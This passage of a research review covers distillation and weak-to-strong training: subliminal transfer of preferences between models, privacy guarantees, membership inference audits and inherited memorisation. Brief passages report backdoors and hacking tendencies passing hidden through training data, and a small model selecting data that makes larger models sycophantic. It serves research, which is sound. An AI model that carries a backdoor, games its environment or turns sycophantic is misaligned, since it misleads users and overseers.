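A weak supervisor and a strong student usually differ in size, so they cannot have identical starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number sequences can still pass a preference between such models. They compared students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal with control students trained on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain in those runs.

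| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of 160 million and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
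| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every kind of pair had more successful runs than chance would explain, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. But between Pythia models of different sizes, more than four fifths of the runs showed no clear transfer. The gains in the other runs were usually small, though some were larger, up to 44.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

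Preferences passed more reliably through soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from these probabilities. A preference for bears passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to every larger one they tried, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but hardly at all in the other direction. Using a different model family is not a dependable defence, because in 13 of 30 pairs a teacher built from another model passed on more of the preference than one built from the student's own model.

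However, much of this signal was visible in the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even though the text did not mention bears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. Doing the same for gender would mean removing words such as "she" and "nurse", which the student needs to learn.

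Broad prompts also make transfer between models easier. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites an experiment called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday requests instead of continuing numbers. The experimenters removed answers that mentioned the thing the teacher preferred, but the preference still reached other model families. However, Feng and colleagues report that human and AI readers could often identify the preference from subtle clues in the filtered text. Phantom transfer may therefore be mostly visible bias that the filter missed.

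A weak model can also influence a stronger one by selecting its training data. Hu and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters to select 25,000 preference examples from 740,000 existing ones. They kept the examples where telling the small model to be extremely sycophantic most increased its preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. Training on this selection made other models more sycophantic, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Developers often use small models to filter data, so this could happen in practice, though an accidental bias would presumably have a weaker effect than such an extreme instruction.

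A dataset can carry a trait even if one student trained on it doesn't acquire that trait. Hu and colleagues developed a method that searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset, and 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered from number sequences named the right animal. The method also worked on datasets that had barely changed the students trained on them. Some of those students acquired the preference after a small change in training, such as adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt.

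### Demographic bias has not had a direct test

None of these studies of subliminal learning appears to measure a gap between demographic groups, and there may be no published study that does. The nearest examples are the preferences for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom that Feng and colleagues studied with phantom transfer. A preference for a religion is closer to social bias than a preference for owls, but naming Catholicism more often is not the same as treating Catholic job applicants better than equally qualified Muslim ones.

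A demographic bias may be harder to transmit than a favourite animal because it is more complex. The student has to change its decision according to a person's group, rather than learn a single answer. More complex behaviours can still transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports hidden transfer of a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a trigger) and of a tendency to hack in a simulated environment, although these results were sensitive to the exact set-up. Even simple preferences do not transfer reliably. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompting the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

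On the other hand, pretrained models already contain stereotypes, and strengthening an existing tendency might be easier than creating a new one. Small effects could also matter more for fairness than for favourite animals. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' Adult experiment, demographic parity improved by at most about 3 percentage points. The typical successful transfer between Pythia models of different sizes was 1.9 points, so a similar shift in decisions about people could undo much of such an improvement. However, the two numbers measure different things, and most transfers between different models failed.

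A direct test could use a small model with a known gender bias to write several hundred thousand arithmetic solutions that mention no people. One copy of a larger model from another family would train on these, and a control copy would train on solutions from an unbiased version of the small model. If the first copy showed a larger gender gap on biographies than the control, and the difference persisted over several runs, the bias must have passed through the arithmetic.

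## Does a supervisor's privacy protection survive the training of a stronger model?

If a supervisor has a differential privacy guarantee, every student trained on its labels has the same guarantee for the supervisor's training set, however large the student is. The guarantee does not cover the transfer set. In the hospital's case, it protects the patients whose records trained the small model, but not those whose records the small model labelled. If the supervisor has no guarantee, the student inherits none, and researchers have often been able to tell from a student alone which records its teacher had trained on.

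### Why a student can't weaken the guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee still holds after any later computation that doesn't use the private data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard statement of this property, known as post-processing invariance.

Write $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the supervisor that private training produces from the dataset $D$, and $g$ for everything that happens next, from labelling the transfer set to the last step of the student's training. Suppose for now that $g$ involves no randomness. Choose any set $S$ of possible students, and let $S'$ be the set of all supervisors that $g$ would turn into a student in $S$. For two datasets that differ in one record,

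$$P(g(\mathcal{A}(D_1)) \in S) = P(\mathcal{A}(D_1) \in S') \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\mathcal{A}(D_2) \in S') + \delta = e^{\varepsilon} P(g(\mathcal{A}(D_2)) \in S) + \delta.$$

The two equalities follow from the definition of $S'$, and the inequality is the supervisor's privacy guarantee. The student therefore satisfies the definition of privacy with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Real training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, but the inequality holds for every fixed sequence of random choices, so it also holds on average.

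This argument does not depend on the student's size. A larger student may be better at picking up faint patterns in the weak labels, but the limit applies to every possible way of using them. The developer can also ask the supervisor for any number of labels without further loss of privacy.

The argument requires $g$ to be the same for both datasets, so the private records must not influence the student except through the supervisor. A developer could break this condition without noticing, for example by using the supervisor's training set to decide when to stop training the student, or to train a filter that discards doubtful weak labels.

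### What an epsilon of 1 allows

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was in the supervisor's training set, and then studies the student. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply the odds by the probability of getting this student if your record was included, divided by the probability if it was not. If $\delta$ is zero, that ratio is at most $e^\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, odds of 1 to 1 become at most 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of about 73%.

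In general, an observer who starts at probability $p$ can reach at most

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest final probability, starting at 50% | Highest final probability, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

A small positive $\delta$ allows rare exceptions to these limits.

Privacy guarantees usually cover single records, but a hospital patient may have several. If a patient has five records in the supervisor's training set and $\varepsilon$ is 1 for each, the guarantee for the patient is only $\varepsilon = 5$. An observer's confidence that the patient's records were in the set could then rise from 50% to 99%.

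The last row of the table shows that a valid guarantee can still ensure almost no privacy. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) note that developers often choose values of $\varepsilon$ this uninformative, though many argue that the added noise still has practical benefits. A student inherits its supervisor's $\varepsilon$, so a developer who knows only that the supervisor "was trained with differential privacy" knows very little about the student's privacy guarantee.

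### Adding the noise to the labels

A developer can also protect the training data without training any supervisor privately. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced a method called PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which adds noise to the labels instead:

1. Split the private data into separate parts and train one ordinary model, a teacher, on each part.
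2. Give all the teachers the same public, unlabelled example and count their votes for each answer.
3. Add random noise to each count. The answer with the highest noisy count becomes the label.
4. Train a student on a fixed number of these labels, and release only the student.

Each record belongs to one part, so changing it can change at most one teacher's vote. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\gamma$, which makes each label $2\gamma$-differentially private. With $\gamma = 0.05$, each label adds at most 0.1 to the privacy loss, so 100 labels add at most 10 by simple addition. A tighter general formula lowers this bound to 5.80, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

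Papernot and colleagues lower the figure again, to 2.04, by accounting for how strongly the teachers agree. If 240 out of 250 teachers read an image as a 7, one changed vote would almost never change the label, so the label reveals hardly anything about any one record. The 2.04 figure also depends on the private data, so strictly it needs added noise before publication, which the published values omit.

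They tested PATE with 250 teachers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photographs.

| Dataset | Labels used | $\varepsilon$ | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| SVHN | 500 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

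The MNIST result with 100 labels is impressive, since using ten times as many labels raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, or one image in the 1,000-image test set. The SVHN results are less comforting, because an $\varepsilon$ of 8.19 allows an observer to go from 50% confidence that a particular record was in the training data to near certainty.

The best students were also more accurate than the noisy votes used as their labels, reaching 98.10% on MNIST and 90.66% on SVHN, compared with 93.18% and 87.79% for the votes. This resembles weak-to-strong generalisation, although these students improved by also learning from thousands of unlabelled images and did not start from a large pretrained model.

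PATE might suit a strong pretrained student. If weak labels only have to draw out abilities the student already has, as Burns and colleagues suggest, a few hundred labels may be enough, which keeps the privacy loss low. But the developer needs enough private data to train many separate supervisors, and Papernot and colleagues expect the number of supervisors needed to grow with the number of possible answers. PATE would be much harder to use for free text, where the possible answers are practically unlimited.

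### What limits a student when its supervisor has no guarantee

For a supervisor with no guarantee, a weaker argument still applies, which Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, use as their starting point. Anyone who has the supervisor and the transfer set could train a student in the same way and attack that student. Every attack on the student is therefore also an indirect attack on the supervisor, so the best attack on the student can't beat the best attack on the supervisor. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

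$$I(D;\text{student}) \le I(D;\text{supervisor}),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another.

The inequality limits attacks on the student only relative to attacks on the supervisor. If the best attack identifies 95% of the supervisor's training records, the inequality doesn't rule out an equally good attack on the student. Differential privacy would limit both attacks in advance.

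The inequality also concerns only the best possible attacks, so a particular attack can still do better on the student. In a similar case, Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks on students worked better than attacks on the labels the students had trained on, even though training a student can't add information about the teacher's data. They suggest that training makes the information in the labels easier to find.

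*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) seems to contradict the data-processing argument more directly. It compares language models with their distilled students and reports ten statistically significant differences in attack accuracy. In seven of them, the student was easier to attack.

The one pair described in detail, Llama 3.1 8B and its student Llama 3.2 3B, suggests a more ordinary explanation. The attack classified 49.9% of the records correctly for the teacher and 51.8% for the student, which is close to chance for both models if half the records were members. Whenever the results for the two models differed, the attack had labelled the record a member for the student and a non-member for the teacher. It was therefore more likely to label a record a member for the student, which looks like worse protection if we count only the members it identified correctly.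 The student may also have trained directly on some of the tested text, and the data-processing argument doesn't apply to such text.

### Attacks on distilled students

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much protection distillation gives in practice by attacking students that had never trained on their teachers' data. For each record, they repeatedly trained a teacher and then a student, including the record in about half of the teachers' training sets. They measured each student's confidence in the record's correct answer, then fitted one bell curve to the scores of students whose teachers had trained on the record and another to the rest. To guess whether a new student's teacher had trained on the record, they checked which curve better fitted that student's confidence.

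The experiments used four datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), Wikipedia text (WikiText103), shopping histories (Purchase100) and hospital records (Texas100). On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, so distillation gave some protection. But many records were about as exposed in the student as in the teacher. For 5% of records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on the photographs, 5 on the shopping histories and 4 on the hospital records. The teacher's dataset had 30,000 photographs, so 5% is 1,500 photographs.

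The records most exposed in the teacher also tended to be the most exposed in the student. When the student's dataset contained near-duplicates of the teacher's training images, the teacher's labels for them revealed more about its training data.

Information about a private image can also leak through a teacher's labels for images that seem unrelated to it. In one example, Jagielski and colleagues tried to infer whether a teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using only the teacher's predictions on ten other images. They succeeded 73% of the time, although only two of the ten showed birds. Several of the others had similar red colours, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being a bird. A developer therefore can't prevent leaks just by removing everything that resembles a private record from the transfer set.

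By coincidence, 73% is also the highest average accuracy any attack could achieve against a teacher trained with $\varepsilon = 1$, if the record had an even chance of being in the training data. These teachers had no such privacy guarantee, so other records could be much more exposed.

The parrot's influence was in the probabilities the teacher gave to "bird", so we might expect softer labels to leak more. Jagielski and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind. When they lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, which made the labels almost hard, the attack found about a quarter as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that higher temperatures made students fairer, so a developer may have to give up some privacy for fairness when choosing the temperature.

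### Audits of distilled language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They trained teachers on 5,500 instructions and answers, distilled them into students with six methods on a separate 5,500, and used seven attacks to look for the teachers' data in the students. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member of the teachers' training data higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

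None of the six methods prevented leakage. One of the strongest attacks had an AUC of 0.98 against the teacher and, on average, 69% of that, or about 0.68, against the largest GPT-2 student. The 69% figure overstates the leak because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Only about 37% of the attack's advantage over guessing remained.

Larger students revealed more of their teacher's training data. Averaged over attacks and methods, AUC was 0.576 for a GPT-2 student with 124 million parameters, 0.587 for one with 355 million and 0.610 for one with 774 million. OPT models showed the same trend. Every student was smaller than its teacher, but if the trend continues beyond that size, a strong student would reveal more of an unprotected supervisor's training data than these students did, though no more than the supervisor itself reveals.

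Pretraining probably doesn't explain these results. The instructions and answers date from March and April 2023, after the release of GPT-2 and OPT, so they can't have been in those models' pretraining data.

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied a newer method called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answer to a question, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token of that answer. In the version they tested, only the teacher sees a private reference answer. For example, the student might get a description of a medical case while the teacher also gets the doctors' confidential notes.

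To test whether a question and its reference answer had been used in training, Lu and colleagues had the student write eight new answers. They compared the probability it gave each token with the probabilities from eight similar models trained without that pair, and gave most weight to the tokens where the student's probability was higher than all eight. Across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, this attack had an average AUC of 0.875. When the attacker could see only the student's text, the AUC was still between 0.66 and 0.85.

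A privacy guarantee for the teacher's training data would not have prevented this leak, because the reference answers reached the teacher through its prompt. It is less clear how much the students revealed about the answers in particular. They had trained on the questions, so some of the signal may have come from the questions alone.

The audit also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of privacy. On one mathematics student model, a standard attack based on the model's error on the reference answer had an AUC of 0.516, hardly better than guessing, while the new attack had an AUC of 0.916. An auditor with only the standard attack would have concluded that the model was safe.

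### When the supervisor writes the training text

A supervisor that writes text may reveal less about its training data than one an attacker can question directly. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) planted test records, called canaries, in film reviews and news articles. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this data, had it write new reviews and articles, and then tried to detect the canaries from the new text alone.

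For canaries that resembled the rest of the data, the best attack on the text had an AUC of 0.74 for reviews and 0.68 for news, compared with 0.91 and 0.99 for attacks on the model itself. When the canaries were more unusual, they would have had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable in the text as in the model. By the data-processing argument, a student that trains only on such text can't reveal more about the private records than the text does.

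Unusual records are normally the easiest to detect in a model, because it has to memorise them individually. In the generated text, however, very unusual canaries were almost undetectable, since the model rarely wrote anything like them when asked for an ordinary review. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, therefore treats auditing text as a separate problem. It describes Meeus and colleagues' proposed compromise, a canary that starts like an ordinary record, so that the model is likely to write something similar, and continues unusually, so that the model memorises it.

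Generated text can match a private record by accident, without a leak. For example, a model that writes plausible phone numbers will sometimes produce a real one. Amin and colleagues measure how often this happens by splitting the private records at random, generating text from one half and searching that text for rare details from both halves. Matches with the unused half can't have come from training on it, and they call these matches phantom disclosures.

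In one set of financial records, 271 of 763 matches with personal details were phantoms, meaning they came from the half not used for training. If the two halves were the same size, we would expect about 271 of the other 492 matches to be accidental too, leaving about 220 due to training. The training half accounted for about 64% of all the matches. A fairly strong guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ would allow up to 73% on average, so this count alone can't rule out such a guarantee or show that the generator had one.

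### Why the transfer set stays exposed

The post-processing proof compares students whose supervisors trained on slightly different data, but it holds the transfer set fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover the records in that set. As an extreme example, a student could store every transfer record with its weak label and print them all on request. If the supervisor has a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 1$, this student has the same guarantee for the supervisor's training set, even though it reveals the whole transfer set.

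Weak labels don't prevent a more ordinary student from memorising the records either. Jagielski and colleagues also attacked the students' own training data. The attacker didn't have the teacher and had to train a substitute on similar data, but the attack found 1% of the members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the non-members. That ten-to-one ratio would be impossible with an $\varepsilon$ below about 2.3, apart from the small allowance for $\delta$ and for chance. Replacing correct labels with a teacher's labels therefore gave these records only limited protection.

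Papernot and colleagues avoid the problem in PATE by requiring the student's unlabelled data to be public or at least not sensitive. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) adds that these examples should not overlap with the data being protected. The requirement can be hard to meet, and *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) points out that developers with no public data can't use PATE in its usual form.

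Weak-to-strong training has no such rule, and a developer may well choose a sensitive transfer set. The hospital would naturally have its small model label new patients' records, because they resemble the cases the large model will handle. It could use published case reports instead, though it would probably lose some accuracy, or it could train the large model privately as well.

Even with both safeguards, a patient whose records are in both datasets has less protection than one whose records are in only one. Privacy losses add up, as Zheng and colleagues state in their composition theorem. If the supervisor and the student each train with $\varepsilon = 1$ and the patient has one record in each dataset, the total $\varepsilon$ for that patient is 2. An observer who was 50% sure that the patient's records were used could then become 88% sure.

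### What the student learned before fine-tuning

The student's pretraining data may also have included some of the supervisor's training data. Suppose some of the hospital's records leaked onto the web, and the company that built the large model pretrained it on those pages. The large model could then reveal these records no matter how carefully the hospital trained the small one.

Whether the guarantee still holds depends on which two cases we compare. If the hospital removes your record from its dataset but a copy stays on the web, the student starts with the same weights either way, and the proof works as before. The guarantee then limits how much the hospital's use of your record adds to what the student reveals. But if we compare the real world to one in which your record exists nowhere, the student's starting weights differ too, so the step $g$ is no longer the same in both cases and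 the proof fails. Patients probably care more about the total risk, but the hospital can control only what it adds.

The gap exists for the supervisor too, but it is probably larger for the student. Larger models tend to memorise more, and a developer who uses another company's model often can't find out what was in its pretraining data.

The random split that Amin and colleagues use helps the hospital distinguish leaks caused by its own training from leaks caused by pretraining. Records that were already on the web are equally likely to fall into either half, so pretraining should produce about as many matches from the unused half as from the training half. Any excess from the training half is then due to the hospital's own training. The audit doesn't remove anything the model memorised in pretraining.

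### How the theorem fits with the measured failure

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that privacy did not transfer, but this is compatible with the theorem because they measured the student's leakage on the transfer set. Even a high extraction rate on the emails the supervisor trained on would not have contradicted the theorem, since stock phrases and pretraining can produce matches whether or not the supervisor trained on an email.

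A direct test would have to compare emails that differ only in whether the supervisor trained on them. Researchers could train the supervisor on a random half of a pool of emails, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, then train the student on public text labelled by the supervisor. They would then attack the student and measure how often the attack correctly classified emails from the pool as used or unused. Pretraining could not help the attack, because the random split makes emails in either half equally likely to have appeared in the pretraining data.

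If the attack's accuracy were above 73% by more than chance could explain, there would be an error in the process, such as a mistake in the noise or a second use of the private emails. No published test of this kind seems to use a student larger than its supervisor. A result near 50% would be encouraging, but a stronger attack might still find a leak, as the on-policy distillation audit showed.

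## Whose training data does the stronger model memorise?

A strong student mostly memorises its own training data, the transfer set. It can also pick up data that its supervisor memorised, but only through the supervisor's outputs. Three studies measured how much memorised data passes from a model to its student, with results ranging from almost none to all of it. The results differ mostly because the students trained on different data and the researchers compared them with different baselines.

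### Soft labels on the same text

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same million passages of web text. A teacher with 12 billion parameters and an ordinary model with 1.4 billion learned from the text itself. A student, also with 1.4 billion parameters, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. To test memorisation, the researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly.

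The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Distillation more than halved memorisation compared with ordinary training, and the student also predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary model.

The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. Of the 706 passages the student memorised, both other models had also memorised 676. These easily memorised passages compress well, which usually means the text is repetitive or formulaic.

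Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to avoiding what they call forced memorisation. Ordinary training treats the actual next token as 100% likely, so a small model has to assign high probability to text it can't otherwise predict. Soft labels let the student stay uncertain where it can't match its teacher.

This explanation seems incomplete, because a teacher assigns very high probability to text it has memorised, so its soft labels for that text should look almost like hard ones. The temperature of 2 used in training may explain part of the difference. Suppose the teacher gives the right token 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 100 tokens. At a temperature of 2, the label gives the right token only about 50%. The student's own probabilities are softened in the same way during training, so a perfect copy of the teacher would still memorise the passage. But if the student can't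 copy everything, the softened labels push it less strongly to concentrate on the right token. Raising the temperature further reduced memorisation, although Jagielski and colleagues found that higher temperatures made membership inference easier.

Eighteen passages, or 2.5% of what that student memorised, is also the most favourable result in the study. The share was 9% for the same models on Wikipedia text. On web text, it was 13% for a student from the OLMo-2 family and 27% for one from Qwen-3. Even the Qwen-3 student inherited less than 3% of the passages that its teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not. The inherited passages were about 0.07% of the data, while the teacher's extra passages were at least 2.6%.

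*From Teacher to Student* (2025), which compared ordinary fine-tuning with distillation on the same instructions and answers, also found that distillation can reduce memorisation.

### When the teacher writes the text

Borkar and colleagues trained another student on hard labels. They gave the same teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the next 206, and trained the student on the result. This student memorised 0.07% of the original passages, the same share as the student trained on soft labels, but it inherited 50 of the teacher's extra passages instead of 18.

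The increase occurred because the student trained on the teacher's output, which included at least 50 tokens, word for word, of every passage the teacher had memorised. Even so, the student memorised only about 720 of these roughly 3,300 passages.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, used the same kind of labels but found that students memorised more than ordinarily trained models of the same size. For each of five language pairs, they trained a large translation model on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, then had it translate all the source sentences. The smaller student trained on these new translations, while the ordinary model trained on the original ones.

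The students' translations were exact matches for the original human translations 3.4% more often than the ordinary models' were. From English to German, for example, the student matched 11.12% and the ordinary model 10.65%. This is weak evidence of memorisation because the students were also better translators, and a better translator will match human translations more often even without memorising them.

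Dankers and Raunak therefore also measured extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the full original translation after seeing at most 75% of the source sentence. The share of exact matches that passed this test was higher for students than for ordinary models in all five language pairs, by 57% on average. For English to German, about 22,000 examples passed for the student, 12,000 for the ordinary model and 36,000 for the teacher.

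The students did not train directly on the original translations, but their teachers had reproduced 18.4% of them exactly. The students still memorised more from this smaller set than ordinary models did from the full data.

Some of the 57% may be good guesses. In one of Dankers and Raunak's examples, the student received only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team" and produced "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", where football is the obvious guess. The result also depended on how the teacher chose its translations. When it compared several candidates at each step instead of always taking the most likely next word, students for one language pair memorised slightly less than the ordinary model.

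### How soft labels can reveal records the student never saw

The students in the studies above had trained on at least part of each passage or sentence pair. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether a student can recover records that are entirely absent from its training data. They assigned labels at random, so no pattern linked one record's label to another's and a teacher could learn them only by memorising. They then trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the records and tested it on the rest.

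In one experiment, the teacher was a GPT-2 model that had memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned to one of 1,000 categories. Students of the same size trained on soft labels for part of the data:

| Share of the records the student trained on | Accuracy on the remaining records |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 80% | 65% |

Guessing would have been right 0.1% of the time. In simpler networks, some students got every remaining record right.

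A linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher multiplies each of a record's $d$ features by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total $z$ into a probability:

$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The soft label $p$ determines $z$, so each soft label gives one linear equation in the $d$ unknown weights. With $d$ independent equations, a student can solve for the weights exactly and match the teacher on every input. A hard label reveals only the sign of $z$, so many sets of weights remain possible.

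With $d$ features, the teacher can memorise almost $2d$ random labels, which is more than the number of soft labels the student needs to recover the teacher's weights. Behrens and Zdeborová's teacher, with 1,600 features, could memorise about 3,100 records. If it memorises 2,500 and the student gets soft labels for 2,000 of them, the student can recover the labels of the other 500. With soft labels for only 1,000, the student can't determine all the weights, but it may still predict the remaining labels better than chance.

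The teacher stores every record in the same weights, so memorising one record slightly changes the teacher's answers for the others. This is how Jagielski and colleagues could detect a training photograph of a parrot from a model's predictions on other images.

Full recovery seems to require complete soft labels. In networks with one hidden layer and 100 classes, setting only the smallest probability in each label to zero sharply reduced accuracy on the unseen records. But removing all training examples of one class hardly affected accuracy on that class, as long as its probabilities remained in the labels of examples from other classes. A supervisor that passes on only its few most likely answers should therefore reveal much less of its training data.

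The temperature also affects how well the student can improve on its teacher. In another experiment, models had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Small teacher models memorised 3,830 of these sums without properly learning the rule. At a temperature of 10, students recovered sums that only their teacher had seen, but did no better than the teacher on new sums. At 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, students with enough data learned the rule and outperformed their teachers. In this task at least, the labels that revealed most about the teacher's data also made it hardest for the student to correct the teacher's errors.

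### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Labels | What the student saw of the tested data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues | Soft | All of the text | Same-sized model trained on the text | Less than half as much memorised |
| Borkar and colleagues | Text by the teacher | The first 50 tokens, plus what the teacher reproduced | Same-sized model trained on the text | Less than half as much memorised |
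| Dankers and Raunak | Translations by the teacher | The source sentences, plus 18.4% of the translations | Same-sized model trained on the originals | 57% more extractive memorisation |
| Behrens and Zdeborová | Soft | Nothing | Random guessing | From slightly better than guessing to perfect |

The type of label explains only part of the disagreement. Borkar and colleagues' second student and the translation students all trained on text by their teachers and had similar comparison models, but the results went in opposite directions. The most likely reason is that the translation students saw far more of the original data. Their teachers reproduced 18.4% of their passages, while the web-text teacher could complete only 0.33% of its passages. Many translations are also short, which makes them easier to memorise or guess than 50 tokens of web text.

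The choice of comparison matters just as much. Borkar and colleagues compared their students with models trained on the text in question, so a student could reveal less than those models and still reveal some of the text. A hospital would want to know what its large model reveals only because the small model was trained on patients' records. Behrens and Zdeborová's comparison with guessing comes closest to this, because without its teacher's help a student could do no better than guess on random labels.

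In all three studies, the teacher also labelled data it had trained on. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor labels new data, so it should write out memorised text less often. Using new data would not prevent the leak in the linear model, where soft labels for any 1,600 independent inputs are enough to recover the weights. But a language model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody has shown that a student could recover them all from soft labels.

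### What a larger student should change

Borkar and colleagues trained no student larger than its teacher, and Dankers and Raunak's largest student appears to have been the same size as its teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová tested larger students, with up to 2,000 hidden units to the teacher's 500, but only in small networks with one hidden layer. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether a larger language model inherits what a smaller one memorised.

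In Behrens and Zdeborová's networks, larger students fitted their own soft labels better. But when they did not fully match the teacher, they generally recovered fewer unseen records than smaller students. This fits the linear model, in which a student with more weights than its teacher has more ways to fit the same labels without copying the teacher. The decline was uneven, though, and with soft labels for 30% of the records, students with 250 and 1,000 units did about equally well.

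Size could have the opposite effect when the supervisor writes text, because a larger student is more likely to memorise any private passage that the text repeats word for word. Borkar and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of soft labels also depends on the student being too small to match its teacher. A strong student could easily match a weak supervisor's confidence, so it might lose some of that benefit.

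A weak supervisor has less memorised text to pass on. In Borkar and colleagues' experiments, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had memorised about half as many passages as the 12-billion-parameter one, and most were passages that were easy to memorise and that the larger model had memorised too. A small supervisor has therefore probably memorised mostly repetitive text, and less often a detail that appeared only once.

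A student from a different model family might inherit even less of the teacher's memorised text. When Borkar and colleagues trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same text, the three families had no memorised passages in common. Passages that were easy for one family were hard for the others. But the researchers did not test distillation between families, and a student trained on an exact copy of a passage might still learn it.

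### How memorisation of the transfer set grows with size

The student's own data are a bigger concern, because larger models memorise more of what they train on. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation in pretrained language models increases with model size, with how often a passage appears in the training data, and with the length of the prompt. That year, Stella Biderman and colleagues found that smaller models don't reliably predict which passages a large one will memorise in pretraining.

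Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, confirmed the effect of size in 20 models from six families. Memorisation also differed by up to 100 times between families, which they attribute largely to pretraining data. A model's size alone therefore doesn't predict how much it memorises.

Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary prose makes up more of what larger models memorise. In the OpenLLaMA family, its share rose from 21.9% in the 3-billion-parameter model to 28.1% in the 13-billion-parameter model, while the share of code and similar text fell. Larger models may therefore be more likely to memorise emails and patient notes, which are mostly prose.

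Fine-tuning is closer to weak-to-strong training. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data. The share of passages the models memorised grew in proportion to $N^{0.39}$ on one dataset and up to $N^{0.83}$ on another, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The largest model, 28 times the size of the smallest, would therefore memorise about 4 to 16 times as much. It also memorised 93% to 95% of what the smallest model memorised.

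In Pawelczyk and colleagues' study, the student model was about 29 times the size of its supervisor, and its extraction rate was 2.5 times as high. The smaller increase may be due to their measure, which counts single matching tokens, including many that even a small model can guess. The difference between the two models could well have been larger for passages memorised word for word.

After a single pass through the data, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorised 4.6% of passages from the Enron emails but only 0.015% of those from general web text. Emails often share headers, disclaimers and forwarded messages, and repetition encourages memorisation. When Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith compared passages that were about equally easy for a model to learn, the memorised ones usually shared far more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. A phone number in a signature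 that appears under hundreds of emails is therefore at much greater risk of being memorised than one that appears once.

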